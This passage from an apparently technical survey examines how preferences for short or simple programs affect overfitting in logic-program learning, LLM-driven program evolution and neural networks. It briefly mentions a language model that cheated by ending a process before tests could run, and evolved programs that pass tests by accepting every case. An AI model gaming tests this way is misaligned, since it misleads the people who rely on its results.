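One line of the published algorithm would be a more serious problem. Each time the solver finds a combination of rules, this line lowers the maximum size to one less than the size of that combination. This is harmless in the original Popper, because the solver accepts only programs without errors and then only needs to look for a smaller one. Under the new criteria, the line could exclude a larger program with fewer errors, so the result might not be optimal. The line contradicts the accompanying text and is probably left over from the original version, but only checking the code would confirm this.

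The experiment compares the smallest of the tied programs with an arbitrary one from a set that already excludes very long rules. The order in which Popper generates programs can determine which arbitrary program it returns, so the search again has some influence on the result. These limits probably make the differences within each pair smaller than they would be in an unrestricted language. The near-perfect correlations between the paired criteria, from 0.97 to 1.00 across domains, are therefore weak evidence that size hardly matters in general. The limits matter less for the finding that the smallest program can be worse, since that happened even among programs of restricted size.

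### A stronger preference for small programs

Unlike ErrorSize, MDL can favor a smaller program even if it makes more training errors. On the Alzheimer's data, MDL had the highest accuracy of all the criteria, 71%, even though breaking ties by size had lowered accuracy there. On PTE, a data set about which chemicals cause cancer in rodents, MDL again did better than Error, while ErrorSize did worse.

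This makes sense for noisy data, where all the programs with the fewest training errors may have fitted the noise. MDL also beat Error and ErrorSize on three other noisy domains, all with fairly balanced and moderately large training sets. But across all the noisy domains, Error had the highest average accuracy.

MDL did badly when there were few positive examples. The empty program derives nothing, so its score is the number of positive examples. A program without errors beats it only if it has fewer literals than there are positive examples. The five-literal program for `connected` would need at least six positive examples to win, however many negative ones there were. The string tasks had only five positive examples each, and MDL did badly on them.

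The problem appears in a data set about a university computer science department, which has 64 positive examples and 24,585 negative ones. ErrorSize chose a program with five literals that derives five of the positive examples and two of the negative ones. Its MDL score is 59 (missed positives) + 2 (false positives) + 5 (literals) = 66, so MDL selects the empty program, which scores 64.

A calculation in bits might have favored the five-literal program. Identifying 64 exceptions among all the examples takes about 39 bits more than identifying that program's errors, ignoring the few bits needed to state how many there are. The difference allows nearly eight bits for each of the five literals, roughly enough to choose one of the 12 available relations and fill in two variables. MDL may therefore have failed here because it gave a literal and an error equal weight, so the failure is not necessarily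 evidence against using description length.

Ordinary accuracy hides such failures. On data with the same proportions, the empty program would be right 99.7% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative examples, would be only 50%. MDL had the lowest balanced accuracy of the seven criteria.

The results also varied with the number of positive examples. FnFp and FnFpSize did best with fewer than 100, and MDL with more than 100. With fewer than ten, ErrorSize beat Error and FnFpSize beat FnFp, so breaking ties by size seems to help when data are scarce. But these groups contain different tasks rather than different-sized samples from the same task, so the number of examples may not be the only reason for the differences.

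### Why one penalty cannot suit every sample

In *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (1997), Kearns, Mansour and colleagues did vary the sample size on a single task. The task divides the line from 0 to 1 into 100 equal segments with alternating labels. The training examples are random points on the line, and in the main experiment 20% of them have the wrong label. A hypothesis is a list of positions where the label switches, and its complexity is the number of switches. For each number of switches, they computed a hypothesis with the lowest possible training error, so imperfect search again could not affect the comparison.

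The study compared three ways of choosing the number of switches: a description length in bits, a penalty based on VC dimension, and cross-validation. Cross-validation here meant training on 90% of the examples and choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the other 10%.

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, description length gave the lowest error. From 1,000 to about 2,500, the VC penalty was much better, and above that the three methods had similar error. Description length did poorly in the middle range because it selected hypotheses that fitted every wrong label.

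The reason lies in the code. Stating which d of m examples come just before a switch takes about m × H(d/m) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and stating which examples are errors takes m × H(error rate). Fitting all the labels, including the wrong ones, takes about 0.32m + 36 switches. The totals for the two hypotheses are roughly:

| Examples | 100 switches, 20% errors | Enough switches to fit every label |
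|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,017 bits | 1,846 bits |
| 4,000 | 3,562 bits | 3,656 bits |

At 2,000 examples, a single list of 676 switches is shorter than a list of 100 switches and a list of 400 errors combined. At 4,000 examples, the correct number of switches gives the shorter total.

The VC penalty had the opposite fault, choosing about 40 switches with 500 examples, too few to represent the pattern. Changing the weight of either method's penalty only moved the problem to other sample sizes. When Kearns and colleagues halved the VC penalty, error fell on small samples, but the method then overfitted larger ones. Increasing the penalty on switches in the description length made that method add too few of them.

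Kearns and colleagues also proved a more general result about rules that score a hypothesis only by its training error and its complexity relative to the sample size, with a worse score for more of either. For any sample size, there are two problems such that every such rule does much worse than the best available choice on at least one. In the first problem, the right answer is the simplest hypothesis, but noise makes the training error fall steadily as complexity increases. In the second, the training error stays flat until the hypothesis is complex enough to be exactly right. A rule that penalizes complexity enough to avoid overfitting in the first problem will choose too simple a hypothesis in the second.

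Cross-validation does well on both problems because it measures performance on examples that the hypothesis was not fitted to. In the main experiment, it was not the best method at any sample size, but it stayed close to the best. But it leaves fewer examples for training, which can matter a great deal if the examples held out are the ones needed for learning.

Hocquette and Cropper cite Kearns and colleagues' work to support their finding that MDL struggles with little data. That work supports the broader point that a fixed penalty will be wrong for some sample sizes. But in Kearns and colleagues' experiment, MDL did best on small samples and later failed by choosing hypotheses that were too complex. Hocquette and Cropper's version fails on small samples by choosing programs that are too simple. The two methods, both called MDL, penalize complexity very differently.

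### Charging for programs that claim too much

Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, replaced the count of literals and errors with a length in bits. Minimum message length is closely related to description length, but it starts from explicit prior probabilities for programs, which determine how many bits each program takes.

In their example, the background facts say which of the numbers from 0 to 9 are prime, even or odd. The positive examples are 2 and 5, the negative example is 3, and the candidate rule is that a number qualifies if it is prime. Stating the rule takes 2 bits, because 4 of the 16 background facts are about primes. Stating how reliable its predictions are takes 6.5 bits, and stating that it covers three examples takes 3.6 bits. The receiver then needs 2 bits to learn which three of the four primes are in the training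 set and 3.4 bits to learn their labels. The total is 17.5 bits.

The 2 bits for identifying the training examples matter most when there are no negative examples. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases and the learner sees five positive ones. If MDL counted only program length and errors, it would choose a program that accepts everything, which is very short and makes no errors. But identifying the five examples among 1,000 accepted cases takes about 43 bits, while identifying them among ten takes 8. A rule that accepts only those ten cases can therefore be up to 35 bits longer before MDL prefers the program that accepts everything. Counting these bits thus penalizes one kind of exploit, in which a short program passes its tests by accepting every case.

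Sharma and colleagues mostly tested the method by generating 10,000 random programs per task and using each criterion to select from them. This also separates the effect of the preference from that of the search, because the candidates are the same for both criteria, though the best possible program may not be among them. Message length selected more accurate programs than MDL at all eight training sizes from 1 to 500 examples, with the largest gain, 6.8 points, at a single example. It also did better on average in all 12 tests with different proportions of positive and negative examples, and the advantage was statistically significant in 11.

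The difference was not significant on 30 standard tasks or when 10% to 50% of the examples received random labels. With a search instead of random programs, choosing by message length gained 9.2 points when all the examples were positive and 25.9 when all were negative, but it again gained nothing on the standard tasks. The search used an approximation and could not guarantee finding the best program.

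The new criterion makes several changes. Sharma and colleagues separately tested a prior that favors relations which hold for many cases, and found that it helped only with a single example. Most of the improvement must therefore come from other changes, such as the penalty for covering too many cases. In an older comparison using other kinds of models, Grunwald found that description length predicted better than message length on small data sets, so the advantage may be specific to these criteria and tasks.

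### Learned rankings and larger languages

A system that writes spreadsheet formulas from examples has very little data to work with, because users may give only one or two examples. If someone shows that "Ann Lee" should become "Lee", a program that always returns "Lee" fits, and so does one that returns the last word. The first may well be shorter. Choosing the shortest program that fits is common, but Rishabh Singh and Sumit Gulwani (2015) used machine learning to rank the candidates instead. Hocquette and Cropper describe the ranking as a weighted combination of features of both the program and the data.

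A learned ranking can use program size as one feature, with whatever weight works on past tasks. It could also place programs that return a constant low, since people rarely want them. Learning the weights fits Hocquette and Cropper's finding that the best criterion depends on the domain, but it requires past tasks with known answers, and the ranking may not carry over to a different kind of task.

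In *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019), Saswat Padhi, Todd Millstein and colleagues found that program-writing tools performed worse when given more expressive languages. They attributed this partly to overfitting and partly to the larger number of programs to search. Running a tool with several languages in parallel, from restricted to expressive, improved the results.

Adding functions to a language can make the smallest program that fits the examples the wrong one. Suppose the task is to double a number, and the examples are 0 → 0 and 2 → 4. If the language has only addition, the smallest program that fits is x + x, which has three nodes and is correct. If the language also has a squaring function, square(x) fits with only two nodes, so choosing the smallest program gives the wrong one.

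## Programs evolved by language models

Since 2022, researchers have used large language models, instead of random mutation and crossover, to write the new programs in an evolutionary run. These models are trained on large amounts of human code, so they strongly favor certain kinds of programs. The rest of the method is much the same. As *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes it, the system keeps a population of programs, prompts the model with one or more of them and their scores, and runs each program the model returns through an automated evaluator. High-scoring programs then appear in later prompts. Some newer systems, including AgenticEvolve, also let the model run its own experiments between evaluations.

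In 2022, Joel Lehman and colleagues showed that a language model trained on code could perform mutation in genetic programming. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, credit two later systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), with establishing the approach. FunSearch's developers said that it favors very compact programs, and that this helps on hard mathematical problems because a short program can describe a very large object. This preference comes partly from FunSearch's design, which groups programs that get the same scores on every test input and makes the shorter programs in each group more likely to become parents. This is close to lexicographic parsimony pressure. AlphaEvolve extended the approach to longer programs and to practical problems such as data-center scheduling and circuit design.

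### A request for three features

In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that detect false statements. Each program receives numbers recorded inside a small language model as it processes a factual claim, such as the probability the model gives each word. The program returns a score for how uncertain the model is. Seleznyov and colleagues measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen true one, which is 50% for guessing.

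Most runs started from a simple formula, the probability of the whole sentence, and lasted 500 rounds, with two new programs per round. A program's fitness depended only on its performance on the training part of one data set, PopQA. Seleznyov and colleagues then tested the best programs on the rest of PopQA and on eight other data sets.

The prompt included the instruction "Use up to 3 features", where a feature is a quantity that the program computes from the recorded numbers. Programs written by gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, stayed within this limit, but those written by Anthropic's Claude models typically used 10 to 30 features. The best Claude program was essentially a weighted sum of 36 features. Both groups included programs that beat the existing methods on average over the nine data sets, but the Claude programs, which were larger, generalized better.

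This is weak evidence against size penalties, because the experiment did not have one. A program with 36 features lost no points for its size, so selection never favored a smaller program over a more accurate one. Claude and gpt-oss-120B also differ in many ways besides how many features they use, and a fairer test would run the same model with and without the limit. Seleznyov and colleagues took the top three programs by validation score from each Claude run as finalists, but picked 16 gpt-oss programs by hand because many of that model's best programs were near-duplicates.

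Seleznyov and colleagues find it notable that so many features did not cause overfitting, since statistical learning theory warns that they can. They add that the usual explanations for why large neural networks generalize, such as a bias in gradient descent, don't apply to a search that writes programs directly. They suggest that the language model's prior knowledge and the selection of whole programs may together prevent overfitting.

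The size of the training set makes the result less surprising. PopQA's training set has at least 1,800 claims, while a weighted sum of 36 fixed features with a threshold has a VC dimension of 37. A run also tests only about 1,000 programs, far fewer than ordinary genetic programming does. On Domingos's account, this gave the runs less opportunity to overfit, whatever the size of the programs.

Another test suggests that the choice of features mattered more than how evolution set their weights. Seleznyov and colleagues kept the features of two Claude programs but fitted new weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the same training data. They report that the evolved weights generalized slightly better. But on the eight other data sets, the evolved weights scored, on average, a little under one point better for one program and about the same amount worse for the other.

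Seleznyov and colleagues also correlated the number of lines in each model's programs with their ROC-AUC on the PopQA test data. The correlation was consistently positive only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and not for Claude Sonnet 4.0, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 or gpt-oss-120B. In one run with Opus 4.6, the programs' scores clustered at about 70% and 50%, regardless of length.

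Even the two positive correlations don't show that length helps. Programs often get both longer and better as a run goes on, so length and performance would be correlated even if the extra lines did nothing. The comparison between models is also shaky, because the ten Claude runs covered five models, an average of two each.

The programs did worse on a different task, predicting the quality of longer answers such as translations and summaries. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, five Claude programs averaged between 53.7 and 54.5, and eight gpt-oss programs between 50.4 and 54.4. The larger programs again did better, but the simple formula the runs started from scored 54.4, so no program beat it by more than 0.1 points.

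### Shorter programs that predict better

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, found the opposite pattern. Shorter programs were associated with more accurate predictions of how scripted agents, people and agents run by a language model would behave. Their system, ROTE, predicts what a person or software agent will do next. A language model sees a record of the agent's behaviour, such as 20 moves on a grid, and writes up to 30 Python programs that might explain it. ROTE weights each program by how well it fits the record and combines their predictions. Jha and colleagues stress that the likelihood, the measure of fit, did not explicitly include program length.

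However, ROTE favored shorter programs in two other ways. The prompt asked for concise code, and ROTE multiplies each program's likelihood by a prior, the product of the probabilities that the language model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the program. Each probability is at most one, so extra tokens can only lower the prior or leave it unchanged. If the average token has a probability of 0.9, a program with 100 more tokens has a prior about 38,000 times lower. If ROTE gives a predicted move a probability of 0.9 and each of the five other moves 0.02, the longer program must predict three more of the observed moves correctly to make up for this. ROTE therefore has a fairly strong length penalty, even though nobody explicitly set one.

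The comparison also uses averages taken at different numbers of generated programs, not individual programs. With more candidates, ROTE is more likely to find one that fits well, and its prior favors shorter ones. Accuracy could then rise as length falls, even if neither causes the other. The scripted agents were also a favorable case, because a short correct program existed for each. Jha and colleagues had written ten simple routines for them, such as moving left until reaching a wall and then moving right.

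*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports a similar pattern for evolved control programs. Raising the number of calls to the language model from 45 to 200 increased the average reward from 66.6 to 143.6 and the success rate from 40% to 70%, while the code shrank from 80 lines to 59. The paper suggests that later rounds remove redundant logic. But the longer search may have improved the programs for reasons unrelated to their size.

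### Overfitting to a public score

Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four evolutionary coding systems on 16 tasks. Ten of the tasks came from programming contests that score a program by how good its solution is. The systems used a public score during the search, and the contest organizer's private tests checked the programs on unseen cases.

Pelleriti and colleagues ran these private tests on the results from 30 combinations of system and problem. Compared with the starting program, the private score rose in 9 cases, fell in 9 despite a higher public score, and did not change in 12. The four systems overfit on 3 of 8, 1 of 7, 3 of 9 and 2 of 6 problems. Six of the nine losses were below 70 rating points, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 points on the private tests while another lost 1,610.

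Growth in program size is unlikely to explain much of this. The median contest program ended its run at about the same length as it started, while the median program for the mathematical tasks grew by about a third. Medians can hide exceptions, so the contest programs that overfit may have been among the few that grew. Still, the result resembles Silva's finding that controlling size did not stop formulas from overfitting.

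Changes to constants could cause overfitting without making a program longer. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common kind of edit, and these edits can account for much of a run's progress. On the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their constants, with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score. If a constant changes from 0.99992 to 0.99988 because the new value happens to suit the public tests, the line count stays the same. Description length might barely change either, because both values take about the same number of bits.

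### Penalizing length directly

*LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does penalize length. It evolves selection rules for symbolic regression, so each program in the population is a method for choosing parents in another evolutionary run. Without any control on length, programs grew longer on average over the generations, much as in traditional genetic programming. Three of the four explanations of bloat described earlier depend on crossover swapping subtrees at random. A language model doesn't do this when it rewrites a program, so the growth may have a different cause.

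Zhang and colleagues put a length limit in the prompt and selected programs on code length as well as fitness. They report that controlling length made the evolved code easier to understand and the search more effective. Shorter code also saves money, because users pay for language models by the token.

A more effective search is a benefit, but a different one from less overfitting. It is hard to find direct tests of whether a length penalty reduces overfitting in programs written by language models.

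### What the model tends to write

A language model proposes some programs far more often than others, even when nothing rewards it for this. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured this in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had language models alter small programs for moving around a grid, 300 times in a row, and removed selection by accepting every valid change. To separate structure from detail, they also reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps its loops and conditions but ignores details such as whether it turns left or right.

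In 150 such chains with one Gemini model and 50 differently worded prompts, the median chain visited only about 10 skeletons. Random subtree mutation, starting from the same programs, visited about 143. Many chains soon settled into alternating between a few programs. The number of skeletons depended heavily on the prompt's wording, averaging 140 for prompts that asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 for those that asked for "a small mutation". Results also varied widely between models. With some prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached as many as 225. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once in that comparison.

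These tendencies of the language model act like a prior over programs. Program size does not capture this prior, because two programs of the same length can have very different chances of being generated. Unlike a simplicity prior, which is fixed before the data are seen, it also depends on the prompt, which usually contains earlier programs or training data.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, studied such a prior without evolution. They gave a language model 100 labelled examples, had it write up to five programs, and kept the one with the fewest errors on another 100 examples. The Occam bound applies to any short program that fits the examples, but finding one by trying every program in order of length takes far too long. With 128 possible characters, there are about 10^21 strings of ten characters. If a language model writes a suitable program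 with probability p, the search takes about 1/p attempts on average, regardless of the program's length.

The results depended on more than length. With tools for running code, GPT-5-Thinking found a program that recognized 100-digit prime numbers with 100% accuracy. When the task was to add 47 to the number and say whether the result was prime, accuracy fell to 80.6%, although the correct program needs only a few more characters. On a task based on SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, accuracy was 50.1%, no better than guessing. Python has a built-in library for SHA-256, so a correct program could be only a few lines long. In one recorded run on prime numbers, the model arrived at the Miller–Rabin test, which usually takes more than a dozen lines. A search that tried shorter programs first would probably have reached the SHA-256 program before the Miller–Rabin one.

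Familiarity may explain part of this, since primality tests are common in published code. The examples also matter, because prime numbers have detectable patterns (those above 3 are never divisible by 3, for example), whereas SHA-256 makes the labels look random. Without tools, the model scored only 52.9% on prime numbers, so it did not simply recall the answer. Singhal and colleagues take the 80.6% on the shifted task as a sign that the model often finds the underlying structure instead of repeating a memorized pattern.

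A program that a language model writes with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits in a code based on the model, so one that appears in a fifth of the model's answers takes only 2.3 bits, even if its text has 2,000 characters. The code is in effect a new language in which the programs the model tends to write are short. The bound on error then need not depend on the length of the text. If one of five programs makes no mistakes on 100 validation examples that were not used to write it, its true error is at most (ln 5 + ln 20)/100, or 4.6%, with 95% confidence.

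This guarantee, like the Occam bound, covers only new cases of the same kind. A language model that has learned to cheat on tests, like the one that ended the process before the tests could run, may give exploits a high probability regardless of their length. Validation examples with the same gap would not expose these exploits.

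## Preference for simple behaviour without a size penalty

A language model's training makes it much more likely to write some programs than others. Random search also favours some functions, even without a size penalty, because many different programs can compute the same function, and some functions can be written in far more ways than others. A search can therefore drift towards longer programs and still favour simple behaviour.

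### Counting behaviours in a small language

The table covers programs with two yes-or-no inputs, x and y, built from four functions: AND, OR, and their negations NAND and NOR. Two inputs allow 16 possible functions. The table shows the percentage of all programs of a given size that compute each kind of function, and the limit these percentages approach as programs grow. XOR is true when exactly one input is true.

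| Behaviour | Number of functions | 5 nodes | 7 nodes | 9 nodes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true or always false | 2 | 25 | 31 | 33 | 40 |
| One input, copied or negated | 4 | 25 | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| AND, OR, NAND, NOR | 4 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| The same with one input negated | 4 | 25 | 19 | 17 | 15 |
| XOR or its negation | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Among very long programs, "always true" is about 75 times as common as XOR. Suppose the examples show that the output is false when both inputs are false and true when exactly one is true. Only OR and XOR fit these examples, and about 94% of the very long programs that fit compute OR. Even with no size penalty, a search that picked one of these programs at random would usually return OR, so it would usually be wrong if the task was XOR.

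This preference comes from the functions in the language. AND and OR discard information, since "x AND false" is false whatever x is, so large trees are often constant. By contrast, in a language with only XOR and its negation, half of the programs with an even number of leaves are constant, whatever their length, and the other half compute XOR or its negation.

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli reported a general form of this levelling-off in their 2002 book *Foundations of Genetic Programming*. Beyond a certain length, which depends on the language, the distribution of behaviours hardly changes as programs get longer. So a random program of a million nodes is no more likely to overfit than one of a thousand. But evolved populations are not random samples, and in his long multiplexer runs Langdon found that even the distribution of tree sizes differed from what theory predicted.

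### Effective code that shrinks while programs grow

Nordin and Banzhaf (1995), in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, argued that evolution itself favors short effective code. Their effective length counts only the code that affects the output on the fitness cases. If fitness f is higher for better programs and f̄ is the population's average, a program's expected share of the next generation is roughly

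present share × (f / f̄) × (1 − p_c × p_d × E/A),

where p_c is the chance of crossover, p_d is the chance that crossover in effective code does harm, E is the effective length and A is the total length.

Suppose p_c is 0.9, p_d is 0.8, and 20 of a program's 40 instructions are effective. Crossover then destroys 36% of its copies. Halving the effective code reduces the loss to 18%, while adding 160 ineffective instructions reduces it to about 7%. Evolution can therefore shorten the effective code and lengthen the program at the same time. It can also favour a less accurate program, because one with fitness 9 and ten effective instructions out of 40 would spread faster than one with fitness 10 and 20 effective instructions.

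Nordin and Banzhaf checked this by fitting a polynomial to ten fitness cases with a population of 2,000. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and counted the original as ineffective if the outputs stayed the same. After about seven generations, effective length began to fall. Total length later grew exponentially, while effective length stayed small and average fitness kept improving.

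They did not test these programs on new inputs. A short effective length does not guarantee generalization, because it does not count branches that no fitness case reaches. They suggested removing such branches with a size penalty, perhaps one that increases towards the end of a run. In their test, a moderate constant penalty removed the ineffective code, but the run no longer reached the best solution.

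The pressure to shorten effective code also weakens as programs bloat. In a program of 2,000 instructions, cutting the effective instructions from 20 to 10 reduces the loss only from 0.7% to 0.4%.

### Why likely outputs are simple

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, offered a more general reason to expect simple behaviour. They consider any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as the rules by which an RNA sequence folds into a shape. If someone picks an input at random, the probability of output x is at most about

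2^(−aK(x) − b).

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute this length, so Dingle and colleagues estimate it from how well a compression algorithm shortens x. The constants a and b depend on the rule but not on x. For RNA sequences of 55 bases, a was 0.32, so adding 20 units of complexity divides the upper bound on an output's probability by about 84.

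Anyone who knows the rule can apply it to every possible input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and assign short codes to the likely ones. An output with probability P then needs a code of about log₂(1/P) bits. If the rule also takes few bits to state, a likely output cannot be complex, because the rule and the output's code together are a short description of it.

The bound has five conditions:

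- The rule must be simple compared with the outputs.
- There must be many more inputs than outputs.
- There must be many possible outputs.
- The rule must be nonlinear. (The language with only XOR fails here, because XOR is addition in arithmetic modulo 2.)
- The rule must not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which have a short description that compression algorithms miss.

A counterexample shows why the first condition matters. Dingle and colleagues multiplied lists of 32 bits by a matrix of 1,024 random entries, each 1 or −1, and replaced each number in the resulting list with a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. Some outputs were far more likely than others, but the likely ones were no simpler. When they instead built the matrix by repeatedly shifting one simple row, simpler outputs were more likely.

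The bound is also only an upper limit, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* reports that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Since most inputs are complex, these outputs can't account for much of the total probability.

### Symmetry that selection did not reward

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this preference persists under natural selection. In the simulations, a genome of bits described a set of square tiles and which sides stuck together, and the tiles assembled into a shape. All shapes made of exactly 16 tiles shared the highest fitness.

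There are 13,079,255 possible shapes of this size, and only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. These 17 would make up about 0.00013% of the outcomes if every shape were equally likely, but they made up about 30%. A symmetric shape needs fewer kinds of tile and interface, so more genomes produce it and it arises more often through mutation, which supplies all the variants that selection can act on.

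Johnston and colleagues found a similar pattern in nature. Among 34,287 protein complexes, the most common structures had few distinct interfaces. The close numerical match with the tile model is probably partly luck, as they acknowledge. Their RNA evidence is more direct. They folded random sequences on a computer and compared each structure's frequency with its frequency in a database of natural RNA. The correlation was 0.71 for sequences of 30 bases and 0.92 for sequences of 100 bases, whose structures they grouped by broad shape.

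These results make it plausible that genetic programming also finds simple behaviours first, with or without a size penalty. They don't show that the simple behaviours are the right ones, since neither the tiles nor the RNA had to perform a task on unseen inputs.

### Neural networks with a fixed number of weights

Neural networks allow a more direct test because training usually leaves the number of weights unchanged. A penalty on that number could not favour one trained network over another, so any preference among the functions they compute must have another source.

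Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible yes-or-no functions. The researchers set the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

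All the frequent functions were easy to compress. Judging by the shape of the distribution, the probabilities span an estimated 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion samples can directly show only about ten of these. The preference for simple functions also appeared in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set.

Their theoretical bound on error resembles the Occam bound but doesn't involve length. If P(U) is the probability that random weights fit all m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

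−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1),

where ε is the expected error of a network drawn at random from those that fit. If P(U) is 2^(−80), the limit on ε with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 is 6.4%, close to the 5.8% for an 80-bit program. A network with millions of weights can have this guarantee if enough settings of those weights fit the data. To apply it to ordinary training, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that training picks from the fitting networks roughly at random.

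### Weakening the preference

Something else could cause both a preference for simple functions and good generalization, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They replaced the ReLUs with tanh units, which have an S-shaped output curve, because widening the spread of a tanh network's random weights makes simple functions less dominant. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64.

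The networks generalized much better on simple tasks with a spread of 1 than with a spread of 8. Networks with either spread did badly on very complex tasks. A learner that picked among all fitting functions with equal probability did no better than guessing on any task.

Even the networks with a spread of 8 strongly favored simple functions, with the simplest about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This preference was still too weak to offset the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. At a spread of 1, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel. If the probability fell by a factor of only 2^0.9 per bit, functions 100 bits more complex would together be 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely.

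Mingard and colleagues also set a hard limit on the complexity of a function's behaviour, rather than the length of its text, and discarded every function above it. Error was lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the correct function. Raising the limit further steadily increased the error of the learner with no preference for simple functions, but made little difference to the networks with a spread of 1. A complexity limit helps little when the search already avoids complex functions. This may be one reason size penalties often left the test error of evolved programs unchanged, though nobody seems to have measured the preference for simple functions in those systems.

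The spread of the weights affects training as well as simplicity. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions from the random networks and the data alone, so a side effect on training is less likely to explain the result. The pattern was similar on MNIST's images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, where a wider spread increased test error. When the researchers made the task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the digit labels in training, the networks with the stronger preference for simplicity had a smaller advantage.

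### Architecture or gradient descent

Researchers disagree about how much of the preference comes from the architecture and how much from gradient descent. Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an earlier paper from Mingard's group, compared how often SGD reached each function with how often random weights that fit the training data produced it. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and the paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of the preference. This supports the volume hypothesis that training finds networks that generalize well because such networks occupy most of the space of weights that fit the data.

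Other experiments suggest a larger role for SGD. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compared random and trained networks that fit a small training set perfectly. Wider networks generalized better because of SGD, not the architecture. Deeper networks generalized worse whether they were random or trained, which suggests that the architecture was the cause.

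Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved a similar result about width for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. A network whose weights are drawn at random until they fit the data generalizes worse as it gets wider, and can do provably worse than one trained by gradient descent. However, the random method generalizes better as the network gets deeper, which is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found.

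Some of the disagreement may come from the amount of data, since the conflicting experiments used training sets of different sizes, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. For several kinds of binary network, they estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient learning's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Volume could then account for most of the generalization when data are plentiful, with gradient descent adding more when they are scarce.

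### Tasks where the preference hurts

A preference for simple functions can also make a network ignore useful information. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues trained networks on data where a simple feature and more complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. In one data set, every image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. The networks still classified perfectly when the complex features were scrambled, but did no better than guessing when the simple one was. Such a network fails if the simple feature stops predicting the label. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues note that such studies relied on partly artificial data because they had no general definition of a feature.

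Not all networks show this preference. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of the functions that networks with random weights compute, for example by how rapidly the output rises and falls. ReLU networks computed smooth functions at any depth and weight size. With tanh or sine units, the functions became much more complex as depth and weights increased. Width had no effect. Untrained versions of the language model GPT-2 also produced fairly repetitive text, and changing their units made the text more or less complex.

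Teney and colleagues then trained networks to tell whether the sum of several whole numbers leaves a small remainder when divided by M. The smaller M is, the more rapidly the answer changes as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new cases. Some networks with other units solved all three versions after tuning.

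*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a computer to design the units' response curves to improve generalization. On image classification, the new curves barely helped and sometimes closely resembled smoothed ReLUs. When the same networks predicted the class as a number instead of choosing among categories, the new curves clearly helped, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

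On 16 tabular data sets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with the new activation functions did about as well as the trees. The best level of complexity differed between data sets, as it did for the logic programs Hocquette and Cropper compared.

The largest gain was on 22 arithmetic and similar tasks. A single curve designed for all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs. The new curve had an advantage in this comparison because the computer designed it using these same tasks.

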